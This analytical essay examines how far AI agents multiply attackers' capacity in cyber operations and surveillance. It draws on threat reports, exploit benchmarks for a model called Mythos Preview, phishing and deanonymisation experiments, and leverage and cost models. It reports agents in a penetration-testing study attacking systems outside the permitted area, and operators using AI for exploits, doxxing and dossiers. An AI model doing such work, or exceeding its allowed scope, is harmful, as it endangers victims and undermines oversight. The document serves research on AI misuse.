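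Many of the operatives' requests were simple questions, including one about what a smiley face meant. But the model also wrote most of the code that their employers paid for, so it was supplying labour, one piece at a time, to operatives who passed the work on. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that these schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure is their total income and does not measure what AI added.

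The main change since then is that people have to step in less often. The North Korean operatives had to ask for each piece of work, and the extortionist directed an agent during live break-ins. GTG-1002's operators mostly stepped in to give approval, and by 2026 some criminals were setting a goal and leaving the agent to pursue it for hours. Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including a Russian espionage group whose agents automatically rebuilt malware that security products had detected.

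Anthropic's descriptions exaggerate how sharp the change was. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the extortionist used Claude for "both tactical and strategic decisions" and called the operation "a fundamental shift". Three months later, it described the people in that case as "very much in the loop" and applied "a fundamental shift" to GTG-1002 instead. The victim counts don't show how sharp the change was either, because 17 organisations in a month and 40 in 34 hours are counts of different things. Both cases are also unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found that only 6.5 per cent of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used a model to move through a victim's network.

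### What people still do

People decided the purpose of all these operations, and sceptics argue that this makes it misleading to talk of AI doing the job. The dispute became public over an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, which the security company Dream described as the work of an autonomous hacking tool. The attack compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Cris Thomas of Semgrep, another security company, objected that someone had still picked the target and set the objective. "It's not totally 100% autonomous," he said, as reported by Codekeeper. Despite its title, SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry called the attack a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents.

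Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told TechRadar that agents had carried out the attack "end to end", using familiar methods. He and Thomas disagree less than it appears, because Thomas is talking about who set the attack's purpose and Hogue-Spears about who carried out the attack. The ministry's description is harder to reconcile with "end to end", because it implies that people also did some of the hacking.

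The point about choosing targets is a weak objection to premise 1, because the premise concerns work, and a person can delegate nearly all the work of an operation while keeping every important decision. If the Larkfield thief hired three burglars, she would choose the building, look over what they brought back and sell it, but the burglars would still have committed the burglary. Burglars can also refuse or inform on her, which matters to the separate argument that wrongdoers need other people's cooperation.

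Reviewing results is a bigger problem, because the work grows as agents produce more. Suppose the thief's agents report 100 promising finds, of which 90 are wrong, and each takes her six minutes to check. She will spend ten hours checking, although the whole theft was supposed to take her only six hours. GTG-1002's operators had to deal with invented findings, and the Taiwanese operator with a large volume of unreliable output. An agent can therefore do most of the tasks in an operation and still save its operator less time than its share of the tasks suggests.

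The evidence of AI labour is thinnest for collecting the money. GTG-2002 had Claude draft ransom notes and plans for selling the data, but victims may not pay, and somebody still has to sell or use stolen tokens. In Taiwan, investigators suspect that people sold ambulance data to funeral homes. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports three suspects, two of them in detention, though nobody has confirmed a link to the operator Acronis found. If the cases are linked, the agents' part ended well before the sale.

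The North Korean scheme is the exception, because the victim was an employer who paid a salary for ordinary programming that the model did. This kind of fraud has no separate stage for turning stolen goods into money, although a person still had to attend the interviews, hold the job and receive the pay.

Premise 1 therefore holds for the technical stages of a cyber operation between choosing a target and selling what the operation yields. Agents have done most of the work in these stages for hours at a time, for a state group and for criminals, using known techniques and making errors that people had to catch. The premise holds in a weaker form for fraudulent employment, where in 2025 a person still had to pass along each piece of work. These cases don't support a broader version of the premise, in which AI runs a harmful operation from choosing the victim to collecting the proceeds.

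## AI for research and for reconnaissance

Some of the work that operators delegate to agents produces knowledge they can use later. Research produces knowledge that applies to many targets, such as a flaw in a program that thousands of organisations run, while reconnaissance gathers facts about one target, such as who works there and which of its systems face the internet. If the thief who wants Larkfield's customer records finds a flaw in its parcel-tracking software, she can try it on every other firm that uses the same software. If she learns that Larkfield's payroll manager is away until Monday, she can use that only against Larkfield and only before the manager returns.

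The thief also has to do the research only once, however many firms she then attacks, but she has to repeat the reconnaissance for each new target.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The clearest demonstration of AI research into software flaws came from the AI laboratory Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners because it was unusually good at attacking software as well as repairing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. This ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than specific training, so a developer trying to build a better programming assistant may also make the model better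 at attacking software.

The researchers gave an agent a program and its source code, cut it off from the internet and asked it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Another agent then filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. The researchers tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got part of the way in 29 more. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the crashes each model caused from one (a basic crash)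 to five (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully updated targets.

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a remote attacker crash machines. The run that found it cost less than $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding. Not all such findings would help an attacker. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit, and it failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines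 separate.

In its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's security contractors had earlier checked 198 of the model's reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. In April, when more than 99 per cent of the flaws were unpatched, Carlini and colleagues had explained that patching was slow because people have to check each report before the software's maintainers see it, and that details were withheld because publishing an unfixed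 flaw would help attackers. The explanation is reasonable, but a patch is also how outsiders learn that a flaw was real and worth fixing, so until the patches arrive, they largely have to take Anthropic's word for the total.

Outside evidence is better for exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results on two tests designed mainly by university researchers:

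- ExploitBench uses 41 fixed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 cases. No other model managed it once under the same conditions, although one did so twice with its own private scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the test's designers verified the results.
- ExploitGym uses 898 fixed flaws in a wider range of software. With two hours for each and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

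In both tests the model starts with the flaw and has to produce the exploit, so the results do not settle Schneier's objection, which was about finding flaws. Anthropic's published comparisons of flaw-finding are mostly with its own earlier models. Even if Schneier is right that rival models find flaws just as well, Anthropic could still be right that Mythos Preview was much better at turning them into attacks, which is the ability that matters more to an operator.

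None of this is evidence of misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or the more recent Claude Fable, and the criminals and spies it caught were using less capable models. But in May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within six to twelve months, and the six-month mark passed in November.

### Attackers who look for new flaws

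In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Several prominent cybercriminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit skips the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

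Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was Gemini. Its evidence is stronger for the writing. The script had many tutorial-style comments, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. Those features suggest that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's case that a model found the flaw rests partly on the kind of flaw it was. The programmer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule, and ordinary scanning tools tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes. A model that can work out what the programmer intended may notice them, but an attentive person may notice them too.

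The exploit was also less powerful than "zero-day" suggests, because it worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. The exploit is good evidence that criminals were using AI to develop new exploits by early 2026, but it had no known victims.

State-linked groups have been doing similar work on a larger scale. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, work that Google says would be impractical without AI. Other attackers tried to make a model analyse code more like an expert by giving it a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws, gathered by a Chinese platform that rewarded people for reporting them.

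GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group with the thirteen collection agents, ran the most productive research operation in the published cases. Anthropic thinks the group's members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two as undergraduates in computing and communication engineering at a university in the province. The group used Claude to organise several lines of work at once, with shared tools and stored notes.

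In one line of work, the group used agents to search continuously for flaws in security products and network devices. The agents examined the software, suggested flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies of the products, revising the exploits until one worked. They also accumulated notes on what to look for. The work on network devices alone produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In separate research, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that organisations use to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its own laboratory.

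The monthly figure counts possible findings, and Anthropic does not say how many proved real. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also tried its exploits on government devices. However, Anthropic does not link any of the thefts to the new flaws, and some of the group's access came from weak or stolen passwords.

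One of the undergraduates had already interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case shows a small group of trained people using AI to run a research programme that would formerly have needed a larger group. It provides little evidence of what someone without training could do.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who worked with stolen keys, is a better example of research by one person. His campaign relied on an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the software behind many websites. He developed and debugged the exploit with Claude in a single session, and it gave him administrator access to at least four sites. Anthropic writes that no operation in its report depended on an entirely new technique, which is consistent with this case because a familiar kind of attack can exploit a new flaw. Defenders who know how such attacks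 work may still not know about that flaw.

These cases support the claim that AI has made exploits less scarce, at least for people with some skill. But a shortage of exploits may never have held most attackers back, since so many of the break-ins in the same report began with a stolen password.

### Research in biology

Research with AI is harder to judge in biology, where an agent cannot check an idea by running it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Three involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The work could also have served medicine, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

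Claude mostly did scientific desk work: planning studies, analysing data, designing molecules on a computer, and writing grant applications and progress reports. In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis and statistical plan, in about an hour. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help.

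The users came from regions where Anthropic does not offer its services, and some had links to state or military institutions. In one case, the operators of the platform that supplied the scientists regained access within days of a ban. This is good evidence that researchers in sensitive fields will use unofficial channels to get American models, as cybercriminals do, but much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not present the five cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent.

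Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, most of the biological agents and the techniques, partly because naming the scientists could put them at risk. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an anonymous X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is accurate for these cases. Even a reader who trusts every reported fact has to rely on Anthropic's judgement about the two things that matter most, what the work was for and how much Claude added to it.

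The cases therefore show that people have used AI for research, but not how much closer it brought anyone to a weapon. A weapon requires more than written plans, and laboratory trials with novices are better evidence of how much AI helps.

### Studying organisations and people

Attackers have always studied their targets, and they have used AI for this longer and more widely than for finding zero-days. In February 2026 Google described state-backed groups that used Gemini to find official email addresses, work out who held which job and prepare plausible reasons for contact. APT42, an Iranian group, gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, used it to look up technical job roles and salaries at defence and security companies.

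Much of this research resembles what a real recruiter or salesperson does, so a provider often cannot tell that a request is malicious. The resemblance also makes it hard to show that the research led to an attack. The link is clearest for UNC6418, a group that Google has not tied to any country. It used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or install malware) to all of those accounts. For Temp.HEX, a China-based group that compiled information on people in Pakistan, Google saw only that a later campaign included similar people.

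By May, Google had seen more detailed requests. Some attackers asked for the internal hierarchy of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies. One tried to identify the exact make and model of a prominent person's computer, and asked the AI to find photographs of the person using it.

GTG-10007 carried out reconnaissance continually. According to Anthropic, the group's thirteen scheduled agents downloaded material from chosen websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract notices. Other software summarised the material, scored it and delivered it as intelligence-style reports. A separate set of agents looked for exposed systems and used the findings from each round to choose targets for the next.

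Most of what the thirteen agents collected was public, and a conventional program could have downloaded it. The operators used the model to read it and pick out what mattered, which had been the analysts' job. This made reconnaissance easy enough to cover governments and companies around the world. But the operators' own attention was still limited, and they had to choose where to direct it. Anthropic says they concentrated their hands-on intrusions exclusively on victims in China.

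State surveillance has a similar structure, except that the targets are people. Anthropic describes an operation, probably connected to the Chinese government, in which one operator used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and Falun Gong members. Each file had a section for possible leverage over the person. Anthropic writes that the work had once occupied many teams of analysts and that a single office was now producing thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to search hundreds of thousands of social media posts and select 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In Syria, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to profile and approach people who might inform on Uyghur fighters, though Claude refused some of the most serious requests.

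Anthropic does not report how accurate these files were. Errors limit the harm from surveillance less than they limit theft, because an official who relies on an inaccurate file may detain the wrong person, while a thief who relies on one wastes her time.

The hacktivist GTG-50029 used reconnaissance, which is usually preparation for something else, as the attack itself. He used Claude to build a search engine for doxxing, which means publishing private information about people so that others can find or harass them. He filled it with tens of millions of rows from earlier data breaches, including national health identifiers and information from justice systems. He also added data he had stolen himself, including about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which listed people's political opinions. He put the search engine on the dark web, where visitors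 could search by name for people connected with the political movement he opposed.

Anthropic says the attacker targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Much of the data came from older breaches, and some of it was already available for anyone to buy or download. The hard part was combining incompatible files into one searchable collection by matching identity numbers, phone numbers and names. This is ordinary software engineering, which AI models do well, and the attacker did it without a team.

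### Experiments on phishing and anonymity

Experiments can show how well AI reconnaissance works compared with a person's, which case reports cannot do because they rarely include a comparison group. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched for public information about a person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the message.

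| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (generic phishing message) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, with no human help | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The tool gathered accurate and useful information for 88 per cent of participants and produced a wrong profile for 4 per cent. The groups were small, averaging about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points between AI and experts. The gap between personalised and generic messages is too large to be explained by the small groups. Human experts could already write persuasive emails, so the result matters mainly because AI could reduce the time each one takes. After a click, the victim still has to enter a password or open a file, and the attacker still has to find something worth taking.

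In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify people who post under pseudonyms. In one test, they tried to match users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. A model extracted clues from each user's posts, a search narrowed the profiles to the most likely candidates, and a model then compared those candidates and decided whether any matched. They ran similar tests on Reddit accounts.

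At best, the method found 68 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of its claimed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy. To check the answers, however, the researchers needed Hacker News users whose profiles already pointed to their real identities. These users are probably less careful about what they reveal than a dissident trying to stay hidden, so the success rate against dissidents may be lower. Even so, a pseudonym used to protect most people because nobody would spend hours identifying them, and that protection weakens when the work costs little.

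### Which targets become worth attacking

In both experiments, AI replaced work that someone would otherwise have had to repeat for each person. The effect on an attacker's choice of victims follows from a short calculation. An attack on a given target pays on average when

q(V − m) > c

where q is the chance of success, V is the takings from a successful attack, m is the cost of turning those takings into usable money, and c is the cost of studying and attacking one target. The attacker pays c every time but pays m only after a success. Dividing both sides by q and adding m gives the smallest takings that make an attack worthwhile:

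V > m + c/q

Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in a hundred succeeds and that cashing out costs $300. If each attempt costs $50, the attacker spends $5,000 on attempts for every success, so she profits only if a victim yields more than $5,300. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to $0.50, she spends $50 on attempts for every success, and any victim who yields more than $350 is worth attacking.

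| Cost per target (c) | Spent on attempts per success (c/q) | Smallest worthwhile takings |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | $5,300 |
| $5 | $500 | $800 |
| $0.50 | $50 | $350 |
| $0.05 | $5 | $305 |

The people newly at risk are those worth between $350 and $5,300 to a thief, such as households and very small firms. They used to be protected because they were not worth the trouble. Anthropic publishes no costs or success rates for its own version of this argument. The calculation shows the direction of the change but cannot show how many such victims there have been.

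The last two rows show that making attempts cheaper has a diminishing effect. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $50 to $0.50 lowers the threshold by $4,950, but another tenfold cut lowers it by only $45. The threshold never falls below $300, the cost of cashing out. Once attempts are this cheap, the attacker gains more from a cheaper way to sell stolen data or move money than from a better agent. Defenders can also raise the threshold by making it more expensive to cash out, since each $100 they add to that cost raises the threshold by $100, however cheap the agents are.

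Cheaper attacks may also succeed less often. If the $0.50 attempt succeeds only once in a thousand, the attacker spends $500 per success and needs a victim worth more than $800. The phishing result matters here because AI-written messages that matched those of human experts would let an attacker cut her costs without a similar fall in her success rate.

Research costs work differently, because the attacker spreads them over all her targets. If she spends $20,000 to find and exploit a new flaw and then uses it on 40,000 targets, research adds $0.50 to the cost of each. If the software's maker fixes the flaw after she has tried only 400, research adds $50 to each, and small victims are no longer worth attacking. The criminals in Google's zero-day case had planned a mass attack, which would have spread the cost, but attacking many victims also gives defenders more chances to notice. A new flaw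 therefore favours either a very fast campaign against many targets or a quiet one against a few valuable ones. Defenders shorten the time available for both if they use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

Spies, hacktivists and police are not after money, but they face a similar limit. For a security service, V is what it would gain by stopping or recruiting someone, and m is the work of acting on a file, such as sending an officer to question the person. One Chinese operation in Anthropic's report used Claude to name ten private citizens for official "control", a category that included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Software can make it easy to add an eleventh name, or a thousandth, but as long as an officer has to visit each person, the service can reach only as many people as its officers can visit.

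## How far AI multiplies one operator

Criminals are limited by their working hours, and security services by their number of officers. Premise 3 of the proponents' argument, that each operator can now do more, therefore depends on how much human work AI agents remove and how much they leave or create.

Leverage, the number of operations completed per hour of human work, measures how far AI multiplies one operator. Accounts of AI misuse more often report speed, skill or harm, which can all change while leverage stays the same.

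An operation's speed, meaning the time it takes from start to finish, does not measure how much an operator accomplishes per hour of work. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the criminal group TeamPCP as the attacker that used a chatbot to harvest credentials in less than six hours. But ten people could finish a 60-hour job in six hours, each working no faster than one person would alone. Conversely, an agent could run unattended for a week on an operation that takes only an hour of its operator's time.

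Skill determines what an operator can do at all. The paper behind Google DeepMind's analysis of bottleneck stages, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases scale and speed. Leverage is a kind of throughput uplift. Someone who could not have robbed Larkfield Parcels without AI has no earlier rate to compare with, so her gain does not appear as leverage, although it may matter more to Larkfield.

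Harm depends on what each operation does to its victims. A thief who switches from stealing ten old mailing lists a week to stealing one hospital's patient records has lower leverage but probably does more damage.

### The work that remains

Suppose an operation used to take H hours of human work. AI removes a share a of those hours, but the operator now has to review what the agents produce, which adds a share r. The operation takes (1 − a)H + rH hours, so compared with working without AI,

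leverage = 1 / ((1 − a) + r)

In the hypothetical theft from Larkfield, agents cut the thief's time from 40 hours to six, so a is 0.85. The table shows how much she gains from these agents and from better ones, depending on how much checking they need.

| Hours removed (a) | Review added (r) | Hours per theft | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 16 | 2.5 |
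| 0.85 | 0.85 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 6 | 6.7 |

Four hours of checking reduce the operator's leverage from 6.7 to 4. If false leads raise that to ten hours, her leverage falls to 2.5, and if checking takes as long as the work it replaced, she gains nothing. Checking also matters more as agents improve. Agents that removed 95 per cent of her hours would triple her leverage without checking, but with four hours of checking they would raise it only from 4 to 6.7. Even if they did everything except the checking, her leverage could not exceed 10, which is 1/r.

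She could check less and accept more failures. The formula holds the success rate constant, so any change in it has to be factored in separately. If she skips the four hours of checking and only half as many thefts succeed, her leverage is 3.3 per completed theft, below the 4 she would have with checking.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work for the espionage group GTG-1002 should not be put into the formula, because it is a share of tasks and the formula uses a share of hours. It would give a leverage of five to ten, which may be too high. Suppose an operation consists of ten tasks that used to take 40 hours in total, and agents take over nine of them. If the tenth task took 20 of those hours, leverage cannot exceed two, even though agents do 90 per cent of the tasks. "Tactical work" also leaves out jobs such as choosing targets, building the scaffold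 and using the stolen data.

Rodriguez and colleagues published some of the only estimates of how attackers' hours divide between stages. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google how many days a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. On average, preparing malicious software and other tools took about 36 per cent of the resources, and reconnaissance took 19 per cent.

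If AI did all of the preparation and its work needed no review, leverage would be only about 1.6. If it also did all of the reconnaissance, leverage would be about 2.2. To reach 6.7, AI would have to do most of the work in nearly every stage. These attacks were exceptional, and states carried out several of them, so the work in an ordinary theft may be divided differently among the stages.

Rodriguez and colleagues consider falling attack costs the main risk that advanced AI poses in this area. They propose tracking the cost of a fixed "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track consumer prices. Such a series would be useful, but their first result is out of date. An early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, and models have improved a lot since.

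### An experiment with penetration testers

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring leverage directly, in *Beyond Automation*. They studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers checked each reported weakness against evidence of what the participant had done.

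| Average result | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Findings of high or critical severity | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Score weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 | 2.5 |
| Share who made findings inside the internal network | 65% | 15% | 4.3 |

Because both groups worked for the same number of hours, these ratios are close to leverage. The last ratio is perhaps the most relevant to crime, since getting past the outer systems is closer to a completed break-in than listing weaknesses, but it is based on only 13 people against three. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the participant with AI had both more findings and a higher score. However, the highest score overall was 158, by someone working without AI, compared with 135 for the best participant with AI.

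Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a person. It made 22 valid findings and scored 76, better than the average participant who had its help, but it never got into the internal network. Leverage could therefore be very high for shallow work, because the agent needed hardly any human time. Deeper work still needed people's frequent attention. The participants with AI intervened 1,131 times in total, about once every eight or nine minutes each. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next. Someone interrupted that often would struggle to run several operations at once.

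Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI also attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. A criminal would not care about permission, but stray attacks could waste time and alert defenders.

The experiment supports premise 3 for the technical stages of an intrusion, where the gain was roughly two to four times. The gain could be larger with a stronger model or an operator who learns to leave the agent alone for longer. It could be smaller for a complete crime, because nobody in the experiment had to sell data, collect a ransom or avoid arrest.

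Researchers rarely measure review time. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, counts the price of the model and paid data lookups but excludes the time analysts spend reviewing results. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used AI for it in the past year. Three quarters of those users said they did substantial checking before relying on the model's output. That suggests r is well above zero, but the survey doesn't show how large it is.

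### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues studied real misuse rather than experiments with volunteers. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account's user had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in the catalogue. The median account had used AI for 16 techniques, a range that they say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

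Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 67 per cent (560 accounts) sought help with malware, while only 6.5 per cent (54 accounts) used AI to move through a victim's network. In the attacks that Google's experts assessed, preparation took about a third of the operators' time on average. If the same was true of these users, AI that helped only with preparation would have raised their output by at most about half.

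Between the first and second halves of the year, however, requests connected with finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent and those connected with automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent, while requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent.

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Because of how they calculate the score, this increase does not show that more attacks succeeded.

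The score has three components: the user's threat profile, how much the model helped with the harm the user intended, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so the result is zero if any of them is missing, because an attack with no victim does no damage. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware before he used it. An account with 30 points for its threat profile, 25 for the model's contribution and none for impact therefore scores 55 rather than zero. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means a high score indicates a worrying user who may never have harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

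The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because their records were detailed enough to classify, so the sample probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily compared with those who asked for a single script. It excludes people Anthropic never caught and those who used only other companies' models. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. If Anthropic became better at recognising live intrusions during the year, the share of high-risk accounts would have risen even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

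The study is good evidence of what people who misuse Claude ask it to do. It cannot establish how much more one operator can do with Claude, because it doesn't record how many hours these people worked or how many operations they completed.

### Who gains most

An average gain from AI could hide large differences between operators. If AI mainly helps experts, it multiplies the output of a fairly small group. If it helps novices as much, it also adds new attackers.

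Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of an account's risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill statistically accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the people AI helps most are not necessarily the most technically skilled, and that whether they use it for hands-on work inside a network matters more.

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's skill "largely determines" how effectively he can use AI (Biasini, 2026). In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini analysed logs of the prompts attackers had typed into tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally left these logs from their own computers exposed online. Some used AI to write malicious software, others to expand criminal campaigns, and many to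 look for software flaws. Unskilled users could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs did little and their makers could hardly improve them. Advanced users got sophisticated and complex results. Discussions on criminal forums also suggest that skilled users benefit most.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking attacker whom Cisco judged to be a software developer of novice to intermediate ability. He used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. It scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 systems, a success rate of about 0.6 per cent. He was less skilled than the experts in the logs but got well past where most novices stopped. He did know how to program, so his case is weak evidence about people with no technical background.

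The two groups of researchers mostly measured different things. Biasini judged how good the results were. Anthropic's score reflects how worrying the activity was, based partly on how much the model contributed. A novice who relies on the model for everything may score high on that part and still end up with a poor program, while an expert may need less from the model and produce something far more dangerous. Skill could therefore be weakly related to Anthropic's score and still largely determine results.

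The samples could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic could classify only accounts that left enough evidence of malicious activity, which would exclude many novices who gave up early. Among those who remained, skill would seem to matter less than it does among everyone who tries. The attackers in the Talos logs carelessly exposed their own records, and nobody knows how they compare with more careful attackers. Biasini describes cases but does not report a correlation to compare with Anthropic's.

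To settle the question, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same realistic operations to carry out, with and without AI, and compare the gains. Until someone does, the Talos findings are the better guide to who succeeds, because they concern what attackers managed to build. Still, the Anthropic correlation is a reason not to assume unskilled users are harmless.

### From uplift to expected loss

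Neither leverage nor a risk score says how much damage AI adds. Quantitative risk models try to estimate it by breaking the damage into factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages worked. Small improvements across stages therefore multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five stages, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. The whole attack succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70 per cent, the whole attack succeeds 16.8 per cent of the time, more than twice as often.

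| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 7.8% | 16.8% | 2.2 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Expected yearly loss | $3.9 million | $15.1 million | 3.9 |

Expected loss almost quadruples, even though no single factor grows to much more than double. Leverage mainly affects the number of attempts, in the second row, while help for novices affects the first row.

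The column with AI is the hard one to fill with real numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes a method published in 2025 that has become one of the field's few foundations. Modellers use historical data to estimate each factor without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could pass particular tests. In December 2025, researchers applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

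Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each factor, an expert read a description of a test task and assumed that attackers had a model capable of solving it. The expert then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

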